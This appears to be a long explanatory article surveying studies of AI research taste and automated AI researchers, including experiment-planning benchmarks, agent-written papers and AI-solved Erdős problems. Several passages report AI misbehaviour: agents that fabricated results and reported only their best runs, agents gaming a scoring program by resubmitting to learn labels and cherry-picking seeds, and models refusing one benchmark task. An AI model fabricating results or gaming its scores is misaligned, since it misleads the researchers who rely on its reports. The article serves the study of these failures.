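A researcher rarely starts with two written options, one of which is known to be better. Anthropic's test comes closest to real work in this respect, because the model has to think of its own next step. But a person has already chosen the problem, and the way the moment was chosen means there is probably something better to do.

Tests based on published papers leave out much of the difficulty of judging research too. Most failed ideas never reach a paper. Even with the results removed, descriptions of methods contain some hindsight, because researchers usually describe the version they settled on after their experiments.

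An imperfect judge could still be valuable. Suppose one idea in 100 works, and a judge classifies 77% of good ideas and 77% of bad ones correctly. This figure is only illustrative, because classifying single ideas is a different task from comparing pairs. Out of 1,000 ideas, the judge would approve about eight of the ten good ones and 228 of the 990 bad ones. A laboratory that tested only the approved ideas would need about 31 experiments for each success instead of 100.

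The judge would also reject about two of the ten good ideas. If it was trained on citations or expert preferences, the rejected ideas could well be the most original ones.

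## Research taste measured by running experiments

In the tests described so far, models judge research that other people have written down. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research instead let models plan their own experiments, one after another, and scored the results against those of human experts.

Their benchmark covers only experimental taste, or what *TastyBench* calls "tactical" taste, so each task comes with its problem already chosen.

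### The Researcher and the Coder

Each task sets a fixed goal, such as training the best small model from a given pool of text. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment. A second model, called the Coder, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher decides what to try next. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score should come from the Researcher. The human experts used the same Coder, which wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

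This arrangement would fail if the Coder supplied its own judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore used a monitoring model to reject any description that left research decisions to the Coder or dictated the code. Another monitor checked that the Coder's reports contained no advice or interpretation. The Researcher could see results while an experiment was running and cancel it if it looked unpromising.

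After each attempt, the Researcher sees a score on a validation set, which is data set aside for measuring progress. The final score comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees, so exploiting quirks of the validation data doesn't help.

Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within 120 hours of real time. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so a Researcher can think at length before using any of them.

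The eight tasks include choosing training text, training and fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that the tasks cannot end up in training data, but they published one unused example. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's prediction error averaged equally across the languages.

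The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means going through the Zulu pages nearly five times. The Researcher then has to decide whether that much repetition is worthwhile, whether to filter out spam first, and which of these questions to test in the next few hours of computing.

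Splitting the work between the Researcher and the Coder could hide some of a model's ability, because the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs alone. It scored 0.80 on their main measure, compared with 0.84 when it directed the Coder, so they found no sign that the split held it back.

### The experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

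At least two experts, and on average three, attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is higher than a typical expert's performance, but the best researchers at an AI company may be better than anyone in the sample.

The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. In the eight baseline runs, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiment descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected descriptions were too vague. Across all the human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected experiments used no chip time, so the rejections probably frustrated the experts more than they hurt their results.

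### Two ways to keep score

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

A GPU hour here is one hour of computing on an H100. If the expert reaches a score in 20 GPU hours and the model reaches the same score in 10, the multiplier is 2, which means the model's choice of experiments saved as much time as a chip twice as fast would.

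Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker run's final score, counting the full 40 hours for the weaker run. Suppose the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours. Its multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2, no matter how much its score improves after that. If the model instead finishes at a score the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25.

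The overall score is the geometric mean of the results, so a model that is four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another scores 1, which is a draw. An ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 would be about 2.1 and suggest that the model was ahead.

Direct comparison with experts works poorly for models that are much stronger or weaker than the experts. A model that never matches the expert's first attempt gets the same multiplier whether it narrowly misses or fails badly. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference from about the same time (GPT-4, the experts or Anthropic's Opus 5.0) and convert the result into expert units. The newest models' multipliers come from comparisons with Opus 5.0, and the conversion rate between references varied by up to a factor of nine between tasks.

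The other measure, the performance multiplier, ignores how quickly a run got to its result:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) / (expert's final score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution that requires no taste. If that solution scores 20, the expert 60 and the model 70, the performance multiplier is (70 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 1.25.

### How models compare with the experts

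Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, running each model six times on each task. The table gives the results for nine of these models in order of release, with 95% confidence intervals for the compute multiplier.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
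| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra probably beat the baseline too, but their intervals include 1, which would be a draw. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one of the eight tasks. Leaving that task out for every model and for the experts hardly changed either result.

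The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ between them by a factor of ten or more. A multiplier of 10 on one task and 0.5 on another would give a geometric mean of 2.2, close to Opus 5.5's score, even though the expert was more efficient on the second task. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) warns that a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the model is 2.3 times better than a researcher at every kind of research. It also doesn't mean that the model's solutions were 2.3 times as good, since their final scores were only 14% higher.

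The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14.0 months between 2023 and December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn used a statistical search to estimate when the trend changed, and got 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The exact date is uncertain, because when they repeated the search on resampled data, they got the same day 48% of the time and usually the date of a nearby release otherwise.

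They are more confident in the trend than in any single model's score. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise most models' scores together but affect the slope much less. The doubling time also stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they left out the two newest models, compared every model directly with the experts or changed other details of the calculation.

The new trend may look slightly steeper than it should because GPT-5.2, the model at which it begins, was the only reasoning model not run at its highest setting. A higher score for GPT-5.2 would make the growth since then look slower, although it is only one of about a dozen models in that part of the trend.

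The change also appears when Jaffe and Sherburn replace release dates with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Before GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points. Since then, it has doubled every 4.6 points. So more frequent releases of better models cannot fully explain the acceleration.

### Why final scores did not accelerate

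The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8). Jaffe and Sherburn found no statistically significant change in this trend. The strongest evidence of a change was on the same date in December 2025, but evidence that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

Both trends can be correct if extra computing time adds less and less to the score. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.6 after 6 hours, 0.7 after 8, 0.8 after 12, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. Suppose also that five models are released at equal intervals, each with a final score 0.1 higher than the last.

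| Imaginary model | Final score after 40 hours | Time the expert needed for that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 hours | 0.15 |
| B | 0.7 | 8 hours | 0.20 |
| C | 0.8 | 12 hours | 0.30 |
| D | 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.50 |
| E | 1.0 | 40 hours | 1.00 |

The final score rises by the same amount each time, but the compute multiplier grows by a third, then a half, then two-thirds, and finally doubles. The models are improving steadily, and the multiplier accelerates because each extra tenth of a point took the expert longer than the last. A sixth model that reached 1.0 after 20 hours and rose to 1.05 by the end would double the multiplier again while raising the final score by only 5%.

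The published figures fit this explanation. The compute multiplier grew about fourfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the performance multiplier grew 2.4-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier grew about eightfold, but the performance multiplier grew only 1.6-fold.

As another check, Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, which removes the part where progress is slowest. The compute multiplier's recent doubling time became longer, while the performance multiplier's became shorter, falling to 10.5 months when they counted only the first five hours. The two trends moved closer together, as they should if flattening curves cause part of the gap. But with ten hours or more of each run, the compute multiplier's doubling time stayed within the original interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, so flattening may not explain the whole acceleration.

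The saving in computing time is real under either interpretation, but its value depends on how researchers use it. Another 20 hours adds very little on a problem where the curve is already flat. The saved hours are more useful if someone can find another problem where progress is still fast, but this benchmark doesn't test the part of research taste involved in choosing that problem.

### No inventions, from models or people

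A Researcher could score highly by using known methods well. To see how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. Each submission was the solution the model had chosen as its final answer. The table illustrates the classes with imaginary solutions to the published example task.

| Class | Meaning | Imaginary solution to the language task |
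|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe with different settings | Gives every language an equal share and tries several learning rates |
| Composed | Joins published components in a combination that nobody has published | Combines one paper's spam filter with another's rule for ordering documents |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | Rebuilds the spam filter so that it becomes stricter each time a page repeats |
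| Invented | Contains at least one structural component that is absent from the literature | Selects pages by a new kind of calculation |

Composed solutions, which are recombination in the strict sense, were the majority of runs with a compute multiplier of 0.5 or more, while Tuned solutions were the majority below that. No model before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than one Modified solution in 30, but they became more common later. This suggests that newer models depart further from published methods. It doesn't show that doing so improved their scores, since newer models are also better at many other things.

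None of the 540 submissions was classified as Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including experiments that failed or that the monitor rejected, and found no inventions. So the models weren't proposing new components and then dropping them when they didn't work.

The experts' submissions also contained no inventions; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. These tasks therefore do not distinguish models from experienced AI researchers on invention, and the models' zero does not prove that they cannot invent. The tasks may not reward invention, because with one chip and 40 hours, carefully combining published methods is safer than developing a new component, which might take weeks.

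The human sample is also small, at 24 experts, so 8% is only about two submissions. Even if one expert in ten invented something on such tasks, a group of 24 would produce no inventions about one time in twelve.

Anthropic's Fable 5.0 model produced the labels, and it could search the web and take up to 100 steps per submission. Missing a precedent would have made it count too many inventions, so missed precedents cannot explain a count of zero. But the model could have reached zero by treating loosely similar work as a precedent. This is a realistic concern because Zyskind found that leading models tend to describe open research questions as largely answered. The result also depends on how finely the model divides a solution into components, as with Kekulé's ring. The same method produced the human labels, so these problems affect the comparison between people and models less than the absolute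 figures.

### How models and experts experiment

A training run can give a different result when repeated with a different random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values and other random details. Suppose repeating the same training recipe moves the score up or down by 0.02. A new recipe that scores 0.01 higher in a single run may then be no better, and building on it could waste the next several experiments.

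In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between seeds. They later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It still did better than the baseline on average, and it may improve further if it adopts this habit.

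The experts also tended to change one thing at a time and gave up on bad ideas sooner. In the baseline runs, they proposed an average of 49 experiments and cancelled 5.4. Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled 0.6, usually because of a bug. It often bundled several training runs into one experiment, which made the experiment harder to stop partway.

Newer models make better use of the later hours of a run. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the thirtieth hour of computing in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 usually found one working solution and then spent the remaining time adjusting its settings.

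Longer thinking also helps. Opus 5.0 had compute multipliers of 0.58, 0.97 and 1.29 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions of results, set conditions for stopping experiments early, and read more widely. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as it was at maximum effort alone and cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

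If the gain is real, a laboratory short of chips for experiments could make up for some of the shortage by devoting more computation to thinking. But thinking also uses chips, so this only helps if the experiments it saves would have used more computation.

Thinking can save computing time partly because a Researcher that correctly predicts a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. A model read a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and predicted the new validation score. They divided the prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If scores had changed by 0.04 on average and the prediction was off by 0.02, the scaled error would be 0.5.

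Always predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average scaled error of 0.608. Repeating some experiments with new seeds showed that chance variation would give even a perfect forecaster an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error is about halfway between those figures. Prediction has improved only gradually, so better prediction alone probably did not cause the sharp change in the compute multiplier in December 2025.

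### Working without a score

Every task supplies a validation score that closely predicts the final result. Researchers at AI companies often have no such score and have to design their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this on four tasks by withholding the validation data and the scoring rule. They told the Researcher only that its solution would be scored, not how.

The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell by about 60%, from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from no loss to a loss of more than four-fifths.

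The experts never attempted this version, so the multiplier of 0.54 compares a model that had no score with experts who had one. The experts might have slowed down just as much without a score.

Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the final result poorly. This difference is a more specific sign of improving taste than the multipliers, because deciding how to measure success is part of designing an experiment.

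Since the two models lost similar proportions of their efficiency, Jaffe and Sherburn see no evidence that progress is slower when the score is hidden. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the margins of error are wide enough that there could still be a large difference.

### From eight tasks to a frontier laboratory

Jaffe and Sherburn use the recent rate of one doubling per 4.6 ECI points in growth models of AI research, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cites the three-month doubling time in his forecast of self-improving AI. It therefore matters how far these results apply outside the benchmark.

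Their tasks give unusually quick and clear feedback. Scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise. In a large training project, researchers may wait weeks to find out whether a decision was right, and several explanations may fit the result. In an online discussion of their own TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues distinguish taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. They expect developers to build benchmarks for the easy kind and improve their models against them. A model could therefore keep advancing on tasks like these while improving more slowly on vaguer ones.

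Every run here also used one chip and one experiment at a time, while a frontier laboratory runs many experiments at once on thousands of chips. A multiplier of 2 means reaching a score in half the time on the same chip. This isn't equivalent to reaching it in the same time with half as many chips, because extra chips allow more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel work is probably growing even faster, but they did not measure it.

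The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can choose good problems, as NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) points out in its coverage of Clark's forecast. Exame adds that the models did not have to train a successor or decide how to change themselves. A model that excels at all eight tasks might still choose worthless problems to work on. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, their research taste as a whole is improving more slowly than the compute multiplier suggests.

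Other features of the test may understate what models can do. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing, while an expert run cost $9,123. A laboratory could spend the difference on more thinking, or on several runs and keep the best one. Jaffe and Sherburn also made little effort to find the best prompts and software for each model. They suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste, in which case progress could speed up once companies start.

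Keeping the tasks secret protects the benchmark from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair or resemble real research. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks on a checklist of 16 features that make real work messy, developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Their tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's own tasks. But they did the rating themselves, and they acknowledge that the features their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. Another team could test the three-month trend without the secret tasks by writing its own tasks, recruiting different experts and running the same models.

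## Complete research projects carried out by AI agents

*TasteVal* gave each model a fixed goal and a score after every attempt. In a complete project, a researcher must also decide what counts as an answer, whether the evidence is strong enough and when to give up on an approach. Several teams have had agents carry out entire projects, from hypothesis to finished paper.

### Papers in peer review

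The best-known early system is the AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which writes papers and grades them with an automated reviewer. According to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, the system's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. ČT24's *AI poprvé napsala vědeckou studii, která prošla recenzním řízením* (2026) reports that the reviewers knew some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a promising training technique didn't help, scored high enough for acceptance. The developers then withdrew it, as they had planned.

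The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three ordinary papers. The developers had also picked their three papers from a larger set of outputs, and none of the three met the standard of the main conference. The developers report that paper quality rose with newer underlying models, but their automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of only 66% on recent papers, compared with 50% for guessing.

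Another system, Carl, had three of four papers accepted with varying amounts of human help, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). But acceptance is weak evidence of good research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. They also cite experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted.

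Reviewers may also miss misconduct. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes Carnegie Mellon University's tests of two similar systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. Both systems made up results when experiments went badly and reported only the best of several runs.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

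The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first is whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second is how to detect when models that make predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN, become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, separate credit for GPUs and full web access. It could also ask a second agent and three outside AI tools to review its drafts. The original authors gave the finished papers these scores.

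| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Originality scored at least as high as every other criterion on both papers. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to ideas they had early on themselves. The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented GPUs that kept crashing. Neither poor coding nor a lack of initial ideas explains the rejections.

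### Where the projects went wrong

Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the test failed and moved on to a weaker one. Small tests often miss real effects. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that tests each idea once will discard a correct idea 70% of the time.

The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not improve the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, objected that a few failed attempts could not support such a general claim.

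The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

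Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learn from human writing and don't recognise how much they can do in an hour. Both agents also forgot instructions as the days passed. Their papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

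Unlike the systems tested at Carnegie Mellon, these agents did not hide or misrepresent results in their final papers. They abandoned attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, sometimes too readily. Most of their failures involved poor research taste. Kirgis and colleagues also see a lack of creativity, because the agents found no new approach once the first ones failed. Some of their co-authors instead blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on one approach.

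### A second model and the limits of two cases

To check whether Opus 4.8 or its software was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex. This agent found a real dataset to test its alarm on, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for a large experiment or for writing. Like the first agents, which had underspent, it failed to test its best idea properly.

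Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not blind: they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. David Africa complained that the agent's personality paper missed the point of his team's paper, in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review. A blind reviewer could not have had this reaction, which is natural for an author.

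Other objections don't depend on the reviewers' own answers. For example, the personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it, which is close to circular. The agents' AI reviewers had also noticed this problem.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and much of the other evidence so that outsiders can check their interpretation. The study also has no comparison with humans working under the same time limit. A good researcher with six days might not have produced an acceptable paper either, though she would probably have used her budget better.

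### Weak teachers and strong students

Anthropic's automated researchers worked under very different conditions, because a program scored every attempt. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced the first study in April. In that study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem represents a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

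They measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% recovers 15 of those 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75.

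The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and were free to invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of either side's ideas.

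People also supplied some of the variety by starting each agent in a different research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly. Giving them a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse, partly because many sensible-sounding ideas failed in practice. Si and colleagues had found the same weakness in AI-written proposals that people carried out.

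The agents exploited the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so an agent could change one answer, resubmit and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. Agents also tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest. On a coding task, they ran the programs whose correctness they were supposed to predict.

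Repeated submissions probably inflated the 0.97. The best method worked on new mathematics and coding datasets, but a second one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did not adapt it well enough.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Opus 4.8 agents the broader task of correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each method the agents proposed used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

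A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. This prevented an agent from scoring well by succeeding on one easy benchmark and ignoring the rest.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their best methods also helped on larger models and on benchmarks the agents had never seen. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability, but it was loose, since the ability to follow detailed instructions fell somewhat in all ten cases.

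For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. But the researchers' figure is an average over six people's proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

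Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test or revise their proposals. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A single trial run might have shown the researchers what to fix. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had independent, normally distributed measurement errors, the top score would be, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The real methods differed in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

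A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 where the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores. An agent that can easily try 150 methods loses little by starting from a mediocre idea. Wen and colleagues had already asked whether such work needs research taste or only enough variety.

### How original the winning methods were

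Most of the August methods followed the literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a well-established technique that trains a model to favour one answer over another.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training a model to give the same answer with and without pressure. Earlier papers had also used this approach, and both versions were skilled recombination. The agent's main refinement was to pair examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything.

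Model judges with web search also found little difference in novelty. On a scale from 1 to 100, they gave the agents' winning methods 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas.

Chen and colleagues then repeated both searches with a filter that let through only methods another model judge rated as surprising. The winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. The filter itself explains some of that rise, because it selected for much the same quality that the judges later measured. But the new winners did at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier ones. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Opus 4.8 can therefore find less predictable methods that work, but it doesn't usually look for them unless forced to.

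The April study produced stranger ideas, including a method that Wen and colleagues describe as "alien". It uses the strong model's internal representation of each training example, and favours examples whose weak label agrees with the labels of similar examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Its parts, such as comparing an item with its nearest neighbours, are standard statistics. Nobody has to understand why such a method works to score it, and Wen and colleagues expect future agents to produce methods that people find hard to verify.

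### A journal run by agents

A much larger experiment on the discussion platform alphaXiv ended in November 2026. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 papers in twelve weeks and started a journal with AI editors and reviewers. People set the general directions and the budgets.

Two AI judges compared 202 of these papers with recent human preprints without knowing which were which. They rated the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45) and significance (7.04 against 7.34). Models tend to favour machine writing, which casts doubt on the agents' lead in rigour but makes the human lead in novelty more convincing. The organisers noticed that agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing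 tests.

Judging rigour from a manuscript alone is risky. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that rerunning code and checking data in response to important criticisms reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases had already attracted serious criticism, so the rate for all 936 papers could be much lower.

### Who decides what matters

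Opus 4.8 failed in the shadow evaluations and succeeded in the August study, so the underlying model can't explain the difference. In the August study, the agents could use a program to find out within about an hour of work whether an idea had helped, and they could try again many times. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves how large a test should be, which criticism was serious and whether the paper answered the question.

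People had made many of those decisions before the August agents started. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, inspected examples from each benchmark by hand and set the rules against damaging a model's other abilities. These choices mattered because the agents could raise a score without fixing the failure it was meant to measure. When Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents on a single benchmark for resisting instructions hidden in data, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap and made the model worse.

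The two studies also differed in the length of experiments, the number of attempts and the kind of result required, so the score may not explain the whole contrast. Researchers could test its effect more cleanly on the TabPFN question by measuring how well an alarm works on hidden datasets and giving that score to only one of two groups of agents. If the agents with the score explored longer and found a better alarm, the missing feedback would explain much of the original failure.

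A reliable AI reviewer could in principle provide such a score for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues find it somewhat promising that their reviewing agent kept rejecting bad papers. But the agent reviewed no good papers, so it may reject everything.

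## New results in mathematics and science credited to AI

The agents in the shadow evaluations had no reliable way to check whether their conclusions were right. In mathematics, though, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. AI systems have recently proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. How much such a result reveals about originality depends on whether it is correct, whether somebody already knew it, who chose the problem, and how much the method differs from earlier ones.

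### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues online. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of these problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

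Models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. They had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different software, and it solved three more. The table covers all its attempts.

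| Problem | Question, in simplified form | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours to keep neighbours different, if two colours nearly suffice for every finite part? | No, if "nearly" is strict enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
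| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n numbers always involve far more than log n different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can every fractional exponent from 1 up to 2 describe how many links a network can have while avoiding some pattern? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs in the table exclude failed attempts. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems without success.

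A score of two against zero is weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models, but the repeated attempts strengthen it. Excluding the run that singled out problems 74 and 126, Astra solved them in all eight attempts, each for less than $300. The other four models failed in all eight of theirs. Part of the difference may be skill at writing Lean, since a model scores nothing for a correct argument it cannot formalise.

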